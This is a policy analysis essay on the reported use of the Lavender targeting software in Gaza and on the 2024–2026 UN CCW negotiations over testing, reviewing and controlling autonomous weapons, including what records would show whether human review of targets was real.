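Abraham's (2024) investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, *'Lavender'*, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. They told him that the Lavender software marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

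In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview, the international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explain how it works, drawing partly on press investigations:

1. The army gathers data on Gaza's residents, such as phone locations, payments, video footage and family ties.
2. A few people whom the army has confirmed as militants serve as examples. Everyone else stays unlabelled.
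3. The software gives each resident a score from 1 to 100 for how closely their data resemble the examples.
4. Someone sets a threshold, and people who score above it become targets.

At first the army used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's article, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found it 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then authorised its sweeping use. Officers no longer had to study the raw intelligence or ask why the software had picked someone. One officer reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

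The Israeli army (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian, with which +972 had shared its material. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one. It said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm. It also rejected "outright" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

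Much of this is compatible with what the officers said, because the army was describing its rules and the officers their daily work. An analyst ordered to examine every name independently may still spend only 20 seconds on each. The accounts conflict over whether the software predicts who is a militant. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the evidence points to the army favouring speed over accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders.

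### What later reporting adds

The most substantial new testimony is in *NAZA*, a documentary that opened in Venice in September 2026 and is named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe interviewing 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. One said he knew of hundreds of cases in which he cleared a strike while a family was going about its normal life. According to Time Out (2026), another had designed the Lavender algorithm to detect Hamas operatives through their phones. That account is hard to reconcile with the army's denial.

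There is more evidence now than in 2024, but it is less independent than the number of publications suggests. Abraham wrote the original investigation and co-directed the film, and the soldiers are anonymous in both. Reiff (2026) acknowledges in a +972 column, *‘NAZA’ is a blistering indictment of Israel’s deep moral rot*, that much of the film will be familiar to the magazine's readers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* points out that Israel condemned the film when almost no one had seen it.

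The scale of the killing is less disputed than it was. Ben Daniel (2026) reports in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and that Israeli military officials had accepted a figure of around 70,000 the month before. A UN commission has described the killing as genocide. An assessor cannot determine from the death toll or the commission's finding how many people Lavender misidentified, or how many of the dead were on its lists.

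### Ten per cent of the list

If the reports are right, the sample check was an assessment made during use, of the kind the French guideline calls for, and it led directly to a decision. Checking a random sample was also a sensible way to start. When software is trained on a few confirmed militants and a large unlabelled population, the training data include no confirmed civilians, so its developers can't work out how many people it wrongly marks unless someone checks individual cases.

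An accuracy of 90 per cent means that one in ten people on the list did not belong there, which would be 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone would be about three percentage points either way, so the true number could be from roughly 2,500 to 5,000. Screen Daily's review of *NAZA* mentions an acceptable error rate of 15 per cent, which would mean 5,550 people if it refers to the same kind of error.

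The software's error rate looks far lower when measured against the whole population, as Patriot's does when measured per flight. Software that wrongly marked 3,700 of Gaza's roughly two million other residents would have classified 99.8 per cent of them correctly.

An average error rate can also conceal a higher rate among people who score just above the threshold. In an invented example, 20,000 people score above 80, and 1,000 of them (5 per cent) are errors. Commanders then lower the threshold to 70, which adds 17,000 people, 2,700 of them wrongly. The whole list is still 90 per cent accurate, but the error rate in the added group is 16 per cent. A check done before the change would not have covered that group.

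Commanders had reasons to want a longer list. Ben Daniel cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000. It does not seem to be publicly known who decided that 90 per cent was good enough, or whether anyone set a threshold before seeing the result. An assessor would want a written record of both, because a team that sets the threshold afterwards will tend to choose one the system meets.

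### What counted as an error

The staff reportedly checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which is not the legal test. The army itself says that a lawful target is a member of an organised armed group or someone who takes a direct part in hostilities. Hamas has also run Gaza's civil administration, so a checker who counted a municipal clerk as "affiliated" would have raised the software's measured accuracy. Abraham's sources said that Lavender occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or none.

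The result also depends on what the checkers consulted. If they looked at the same phone records as the software, they could make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the software was right. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza, taken together, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

More importantly, the check concerned the person, not the place and time of the strike. Abraham reports that the army systematically attacked marked people at home, usually at night with their families present, because they were easier to find there. Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked them until they arrived. He also reports that software miscounted the civilians in each household, that the army loosened its limit on how many of them a strike could kill, and that it bombed several homes when the target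 was not inside. According to Time Out's account of the film, the limit was at first 20 civilians for one Hamas suspect, and the army soon dropped it.

In an example with invented numbers, the listed person is at home in 80 per cent of strikes, five non-fighters also live there, and everybody inside dies.

| For every 1,000 homes bombed (illustrative) | List 90% correct | List 100% correct |
|---|---|---|
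| Militants killed | 720 | 800 |
| Wrongly listed people killed | 80 | 0 |
| Other residents killed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Militants as a share of the dead | 12% | 14% |

In this example, perfect identification would save 80 people, and 5,000 would still die. The decision to strike homes and the number of civilian deaths a commander may accept matter far more here than the software's accuracy. People made both decisions and could have made them with a handwritten list, which limits how much the software can be blamed.

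Software does make such a policy easier to carry out. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The review described would also have caught few of the mistakes, because checking that a target is male removes women marked by error but not men wrongly marked because of their phones.

### Whether advice belongs in the assessment

Lavender falls outside most definitions of autonomous weapons because it does not carry out attacks. Woodcock calls it "not an attack system" but part of an earlier stage in the kill chain, and its results pass through other systems before aircraft, artillery or ground troops attack. The French committee, which was concerned with functions built into weapons, excluded such software in 2021, and the ICRC and the American directive also exclude it.

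*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) explains why that boundary can mislead. A person placed at the end of a process may be "ornamental", appearing to have control but having little effect on the decision. By then, other people have chosen the data, the examples and the threshold. Laboratory participants have followed random advice, which suggests that a final approval can be a weak check. Boulanin and colleagues' warning about autonomous weapons "masquerading" as remote-controlled ones also seems to apply to a bomber when an officer approves its targets in 20 seconds.

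A narrow scope also makes the assessment easy to avoid. An army could put a person with an "approve" button between the software and the weapon without giving that person the time or information to refuse. Two of the main moral objections hardly depend on whether a person or a machine gives the final approval. Scoring people from 1 to 100 reduces them to objects that fit a profile, as Heyns feared, and a glance to confirm the target's sex falls short of the deliberation that Asaro requires.

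Ben Daniel adds that because the law of war examines attacks one at a time, an army can approve thousands of strikes, each defensible on paper, without anyone judging them as a whole. He also argues that greater precision has been used to justify more force. His writing is polemical, and he attributes to AI a scale of killing that unlimited bombing could perhaps have reached without it. But his first point holds for any assessment that looks only at single decisions.

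There are still good reasons to treat software that advises separately from weapons. It leaves a human able to refuse, and Asaro himself prefers it to software that fires. Advice can also spare civilians, for example by warning that a school has reopened. A wider category would be hard to limit, since maps, translation programs and weather forecasts all influence attacks, and the IDF calls Lavender a database. If every database needed the approval of three senior officials, assessors would soon approve them with little scrutiny, as officers reportedly did with the targets.

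Loitering munitions and systems that recommend people for attack also need different remedies, so one set of technical rules would fit both badly. A loitering munition needs a boundary it can't cross and a way to abort. A recommendation system needs reviewers with enough time, separate information, and a daily limit on how many names they receive.

It therefore seems best to keep the definition of autonomous weapons narrow but to assess some advisory software for control and acceptability as well. Bode says that leaving more to machines may be less problematic for data processing than for nominating targets, which suggests where to draw the line. Software that proposes a particular person or building for attack would be assessed, whatever its owner calls it, while software that translates an intercepted call would not. Britain's rules for military AI already cover both kinds, which shows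 that a ministry can include advisory software without reclassifying it as a weapon.

### Records that would show whether review was real

The army and the officers disagree largely about what analysts did with each name, and ordinary computer logs could resolve much of that disagreement.

Time per decision is the simplest measure of human review. An assessor needs the whole distribution, because a few long reviews can hide thousands of short ones in an average, and a record of which files the analyst opened. A quick approval may be reasonable if a colleague has already spent a day on the case. If nobody has opened the underlying intelligence, a 20-second approval is strong evidence that the review was nominal. Staffing figures provide a cross-check. Spending twenty minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 12,300 hours, or 25 days for fifty analysts working ten hours a day, and an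 army that claims to have done this should be able to identify those analysts.

Analysts cannot have caught more errors than the number of names they rejected. If the software is wrong about 100 people in 1,000 and the analysts reject five, at least 95 of the errors got through. A higher rejection rate is less conclusive, since analysts might reject the wrong names or reject names arbitrarily. The soldiers in *NAZA* reported never witnessing a refused order, according to Reiff. That is suggestive, but refusing an order is different from striking a name off a list, and only the logs would show how often analysts struck names.

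Checking results after strikes is the most informative check and the most difficult. For a random sample of strikes, people outside the targeting unit would try to find out who died, whether the listed person was there, and how the number of civilians killed compared with the estimate. The IDF rightly says that proportionality legally depends on what commanders knew beforehand, not on the results. That rule protects a commander who made a reasonable mistake, but it doesn't excuse an army from learning from the results. If strikes repeatedly kill twice as many civilians as the software predicted, the next commander can no longer reasonably rely on its estimate.

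An assessor would also need a dated record of every change to the score threshold, the definition of a militant and the permitted number of civilian deaths, including who authorised it. People who do not know the software's score would have to repeat the sample check after each change. Old cases with a known outcome could be planted as errors in a training queue that cannot trigger a strike. Much of this material would have to stay secret during a war, but a military inspector or a judge could read it without making any names public.

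## Assessment duties in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty requires an army to record how people supervise its targeting software or autonomous weapons, or to show such records to outsiders. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could create such a duty, at least for autonomous weapons. From 2024 to 2026, their expert group drew up "a set of elements" for a possible agreement, several of which concern how states should test, review and supervise the weapons.

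### Loss of control in the 2019 report

The group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. One is that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine, and that states should consider this throughout a weapon's life cycle. Another calls for legal review of new weapons. A third makes risk assessment and mitigation part of design, development, testing and deployment.

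The group's 2019 report was more specific about the risks. A Russian delegate read out the relevant paragraph in September 2026, according to the unofficial, machine-made transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under that paragraph, states must consider the risk of civilian casualties at each stage. They should also consider other risks "as appropriate", including unintended attacks, proliferation, acquisition by terrorists and loss of control of the system.

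The French guideline G4, written two years later, addresses similar issues but is more demanding. It calls for an assessment, which ought to produce a result, whereas a ministry could "consider" loss of control in one meeting without producing one. G4 also covers alterations of control short of loss, and whether it is acceptable to assign the use of force to a machine.

### What changed between December and September

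By 18 December 2025 the group had provisionally agreed on a negotiating text. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". The CCW GGE on LAWS listed measures to secure it:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and pays due regard to ethical considerations;
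- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon may make by itself;
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

States should also take measures against automation bias "as much as possible". They would not have to measure the bias, so a lecture to new operators might meet this provision. The "due regard" for ethics is the closest the text comes to the French question of acceptability, but nobody has to reach or record a conclusion on that question.

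The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the text several times before and during the group's last session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026.

| Subject | Text of December 2025 | Chair's drafts of 2 and 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | "Realistic simulations" of use in operational environments | Simulations, with "realistic" removed on 2 September |
| Understanding the weapon | States should ensure that people understand its capabilities, limitations and effects | States should ensure that people can understand them |
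| Predictability | No separate requirement | Predictable, reliable and traceable, qualified by "adequately"; "explainable" removed |
| Legal review | States "should" review new weapons | States "must" do so, in accordance with their legal obligations |
| Review after a modification | If its impact is "significant" | If its impact is "material" |
| Training | For commanders and operators | Kept |
| Risk assessment | No separate requirement | None; Russia proposed adding the 2019 paragraph |
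| Making or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Removed |

Some of these changes, such as the new requirement of predictability, strengthened the text, at least on paper. The training clause caused little argument, perhaps because it sets no standard of competence.

### Realistic or representative tests

The first dispute was about how closely a test must resemble war. The July draft still called for testing in "realistic" and "variable" environments, but the chair's version of 2 September omitted both words.

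According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Mexico wanted realistic simulations because tests must expose the limits and biases of algorithms under the unpredictable conditions of combat. Ukraine said that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use, since human judgement and control vary with them. Australia wanted the word "realistic" restored so that people could have confidence in the weapon. The United Kingdom preferred simulations only "when necessary", arguing that a state may be able to establish a weapon's performance by other means. Spain would have accepted "testing and evaluation" alone.

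The ICRC proposed that tests should be representative, and Mexico, Singapore and Panama supported its wording. A delegate from Utrecht University warned that if the word "variable" were dropped, a state could test a weapon in a few environments unlike those where it will be used.

"Representative" is probably a better word than "realistic". A thousand simulated flights over a lifelike desert are realistic, but they would not show how the radar-hunting munition behaves near an airport. The British objection has some merit, since live trials can be better evidence than simulations, but "when necessary" lets each state decide when that is. The proposals also focused on the weapon's performance and, like the Patriot tests, did not assess whether crews would catch its errors.

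The December text asked states to reduce unintended bias, including bias in data sets, "as much as possible". Ukraine wanted this to be an obligation, because it regards reducing bias as one of the precautions attackers must take. Peru preferred the wording "to the extent feasible".

### Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable

These four words have no settled legal meaning, and several delegations doubted that they belonged in the text. On 3 September a delegate from Nottingham University offered definitions. Applied to the munition, they come to this:

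- Predictable: the commander can anticipate how it will behave in foreseeable conditions, for example which signals it will attack.
- Reliable: it is likely to function correctly.
- Traceable: investigators can reconstruct from its records what it received and did.
- Explainable: someone can understand why it treated the airport's radar as an enemy's.

France, Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Australia reasoned that a weapon needs to be predictable enough to inform human judgement. But the group did not say how much predictability is adequate, so a state that accepts one wrong target in ten attacks and a state that accepts one in a thousand could both call their weapons adequately predictable.

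Britain objected to the word "traceable". It argued that people may take it to mean tracing an attack to an accountable person, whereas engineers mean reconstructing a system's data and decision logic. It proposed referring only to explainability. The next day the chair instead kept "traceable" and removed "explainable". Chile and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots protested. Without explainability, logs may show which signal a munition attacked but not why.

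The Utrecht delegate suggested a more practical approach, dropping the labels and writing their substance into other paragraphs. For traceability, states should keep records, such as operational logs, that let them review how a weapon functioned. Under such a rule, an investigator would be able to request specific records.

### Who must review a weapon, and when

Between December and September, the provision on legal reviews became stronger in wording but narrower in scope. In December, states "should" conduct reviews in addition to their legal obligations, a recommendation that applied to all states. In September, they "must" conduct them in accordance with their obligations, so a state with no such obligation could read the sentence as not requiring it to conduct reviews.

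Turkey, which has not joined the protocol that contains the review duty, objected to wording taken from the protocol and to an unqualified "must". The United States also wanted to delete "must". Ukraine pointed out that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some members have none.

The clause on modified weapons was more contentious. It would have required a further review if a modification materially changed how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, or its expected effects. The United States said it could not accept the clause, although the Pentagon's directive requires a new senior review after substantial changes. Brazil called the clause "absolutely central" and recalled that the United States had earlier proposed that it refer to changes in the circumstances in which states can lawfully use the weapon.

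The clause would clearly cover retraining the munition to recognise a new radar, while the American wording might also cover moving the munition to a town.

### Control measures as duties or examples

Delegates spent much of 1 September discussing the chair's proposal to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" directly before it could suggest that a machine may control itself.

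This reflected a disagreement about what people must still be able to do after launch. Ireland proposed that they remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore called this impossible for air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway replied that the proposal did not require constant control, only the ability to act on a judgement whenever the law requires people to make one.

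Pakistan's delegate drew the most useful distinction, between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is "an ability to act". An officer who studies the map diligently before launching a munition at a radar has taken care. But if an ambulance then parks beside the radar and the munition has no communications link to anyone, the officer lacks the capacity to respond. Assessors can test capacity, for instance by measuring how long an abort order takes to reach the weapon.

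Delegations also discussed whether the listed measures are compulsory. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel wanted the measures treated as examples for states to use "where appropriate", and Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations. The ICRC answered that all of them are necessary, though their details will vary, and that they are already very general. For example, they set no maximum area or duration.

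The chair's wording no longer included a limit on the number of attacks. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for its return, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep it. Norway explained that a weapon could be limited to a certain number of attacks before someone has to authorise it again.

By 3 September the chair had also added "as feasible" to the paragraph on the factors people consider when they exercise judgement. Sri Lanka warned that this could turn a legal duty into an operational preference. An army could then declare human judgement infeasible in the most intense fighting.

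### The report of 4 September

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Presenting it the following week, the chair described a characterisation of autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures on responsibility, and "a broad range of risk mitigation measures" across the weapons' life cycle. These are based on a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects "can be understood", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

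The chair had changed "are understood" to "can be understood" because understanding is difficult to ensure. The change weakens the assessment of human control. An army could comply by supplying a clear manual that no operator has read, whereas the December wording gave assessors a reason to find out what operators know.

The report is also stricter in that it covers any combination of weapons and technology "capable of" identifying, selecting and attacking a target with lethal results without a human operator's intervention. Hours before its adoption, in den Bosch stated for the record that a system's capability counts, not its intended purpose. Some weapons that the Pentagon classifies as semi-autonomous might therefore fall under the UN characterisation.

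Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), argues that a state may not know beforehand which parts of a network it has to review. One sensor may find a target, a computer may confirm it, and any of several weapons may attack, in a combination that can change from one attack to the next. Software that only recommends targets could also be included if it can feed an autonomous weapon. That might be welcome after the reports about Lavender, but Sari thinks it is unclear whether states intended it.

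The most important deletion for assessment was the paragraph on manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer. In the December version, states would refrain from making or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, with exceptions for training and countermeasures. A weapon that failed assessment would therefore have faced restrictions before it reached a battlefield. The chair removed the paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Germany, Brazil, Austria, New Zealand and others regretted the removal, and Germany said it would raise the subject again in future negotiations.

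After the adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, but it still considered the result a solid basis for a treaty. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, and that even the sentences with "must" apply to each state only to the extent of its existing duties.

### Two limits proposed by the ICRC

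Everything discussed so far leaves each state to judge each of its own weapons. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed that two decisions no longer be left to the state.

First, states would neither develop nor use autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or weapons whose target profile otherwise represents people. Such weapons endanger civilians and surrendering soldiers, and the ICRC expects them to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary, and a weapon that reacts to a profile can hardly determine when that is.

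Second, states would use the remaining autonomous weapons only against military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military objectives through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers and then returns to carrying civilians.

These limits would quickly settle some of the earlier cases. The gun that guards a fenced strip of front line would be illegal, however attentive its operator. The harbour weapon could fire by itself at a warship, but not at a fishing boat that attackers have filled with explosives, because that boat is a military objective only through its use. The munition could still hunt military radars, but the state would have to find out how often it confuses them with airport radars.

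A ban has practical advantages over case-by-case assessment. It does not depend on a ministry's estimate of how reliably a crew will intervene, and it applies equally to states with no competent reviewers. It also satisfies those who object to such weapons on grounds of dignity. But some attacks would need a human decision even where an autonomous weapon would have done less harm. An enemy who mounts rockets on ordinary pickup trucks would also gain some protection from autonomous attack, though armies could still strike the trucks if a person selected them.

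Inspectors would still need access to the weapon to enforce either limit, because a software update can add human figures to a target profile. But they would have a narrower question to answer than whether control is "context-appropriate".

### States that consider existing law sufficient

Russia and Israel say that humanitarian law already covers these weapons adequately. Russia sees no convincing argument for further restrictions, believes that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. Turkey does not want the group's work to lead towards a binding treaty. The United States also opposes such a treaty, and Israel cited it among the states that read the control measures as optional.

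Israel made the best argument for this position when it said that the law prescribes results, such as sparing civilians, and should not dictate how an army achieves them. It argued that people can exercise judgement when they design a weapon, plan a mission and decide to activate the weapon, and that a rule requiring supervision at a particular moment may suit some weapons but be useless for others.

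But a state needs evidence that its weapon will achieve the lawful result, and in this model the same state collects the evidence, judges it and usually keeps it secret. The ICRC adds that existing law already requires users to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of an attack, so it sees the control measures as explaining what compliance involves, not as setting a new standard. Austria fears that separate national approaches will produce conflicting interpretations of the law.

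States such as Britain and China fall between these positions. They welcomed the report and wanted further talks within the CCW. France said it could live with the 3 September draft and reminded delegates that the text was not a treaty.

### The review conference of November 2026

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the CCW's review conference to open negotiations on binding rules, but did not succeed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded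 that it could also be viewed pessimistically.

The mandate allows the text to be improved, but both the December text and the chair's account of the adopted report lack three things that an effective duty to assess would need.

States have no common method for assessing autonomous weapons. Suppose two governments buy the munition. One flies it 300 times over a desert, and the other tests crews near a simulated town with planted errors. Both can report that they have tested it, but they cannot compare their results. Delegates have shared material to start from. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops during the final session on realistic combat scenarios, which the research institute UNIDIR prepared with accompanying legal questions. The scenarios could become a common test if states agreed on measurements and pass marks.

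There is also no outside assessor. The December text asked for effective "internal" mechanisms to investigate incidents, and the chair later shortened that paragraph to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs. So a government that has spent billions on a weapon would itself decide whether the weapon is predictable enough, whether its crews can stop it and, after an accident, whether anyone was at fault.

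Finally, no state has to publish its results. The December text encouraged states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, subject to security and commercial secrecy, and Britain argued that such exchanges can build international confidence. Turkey insisted that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew the munition's signal library could build better decoys. But a government could disclose how many weapons it has assessed, by what method, and how many it has rejected or restricted, without revealing any signal in the library.
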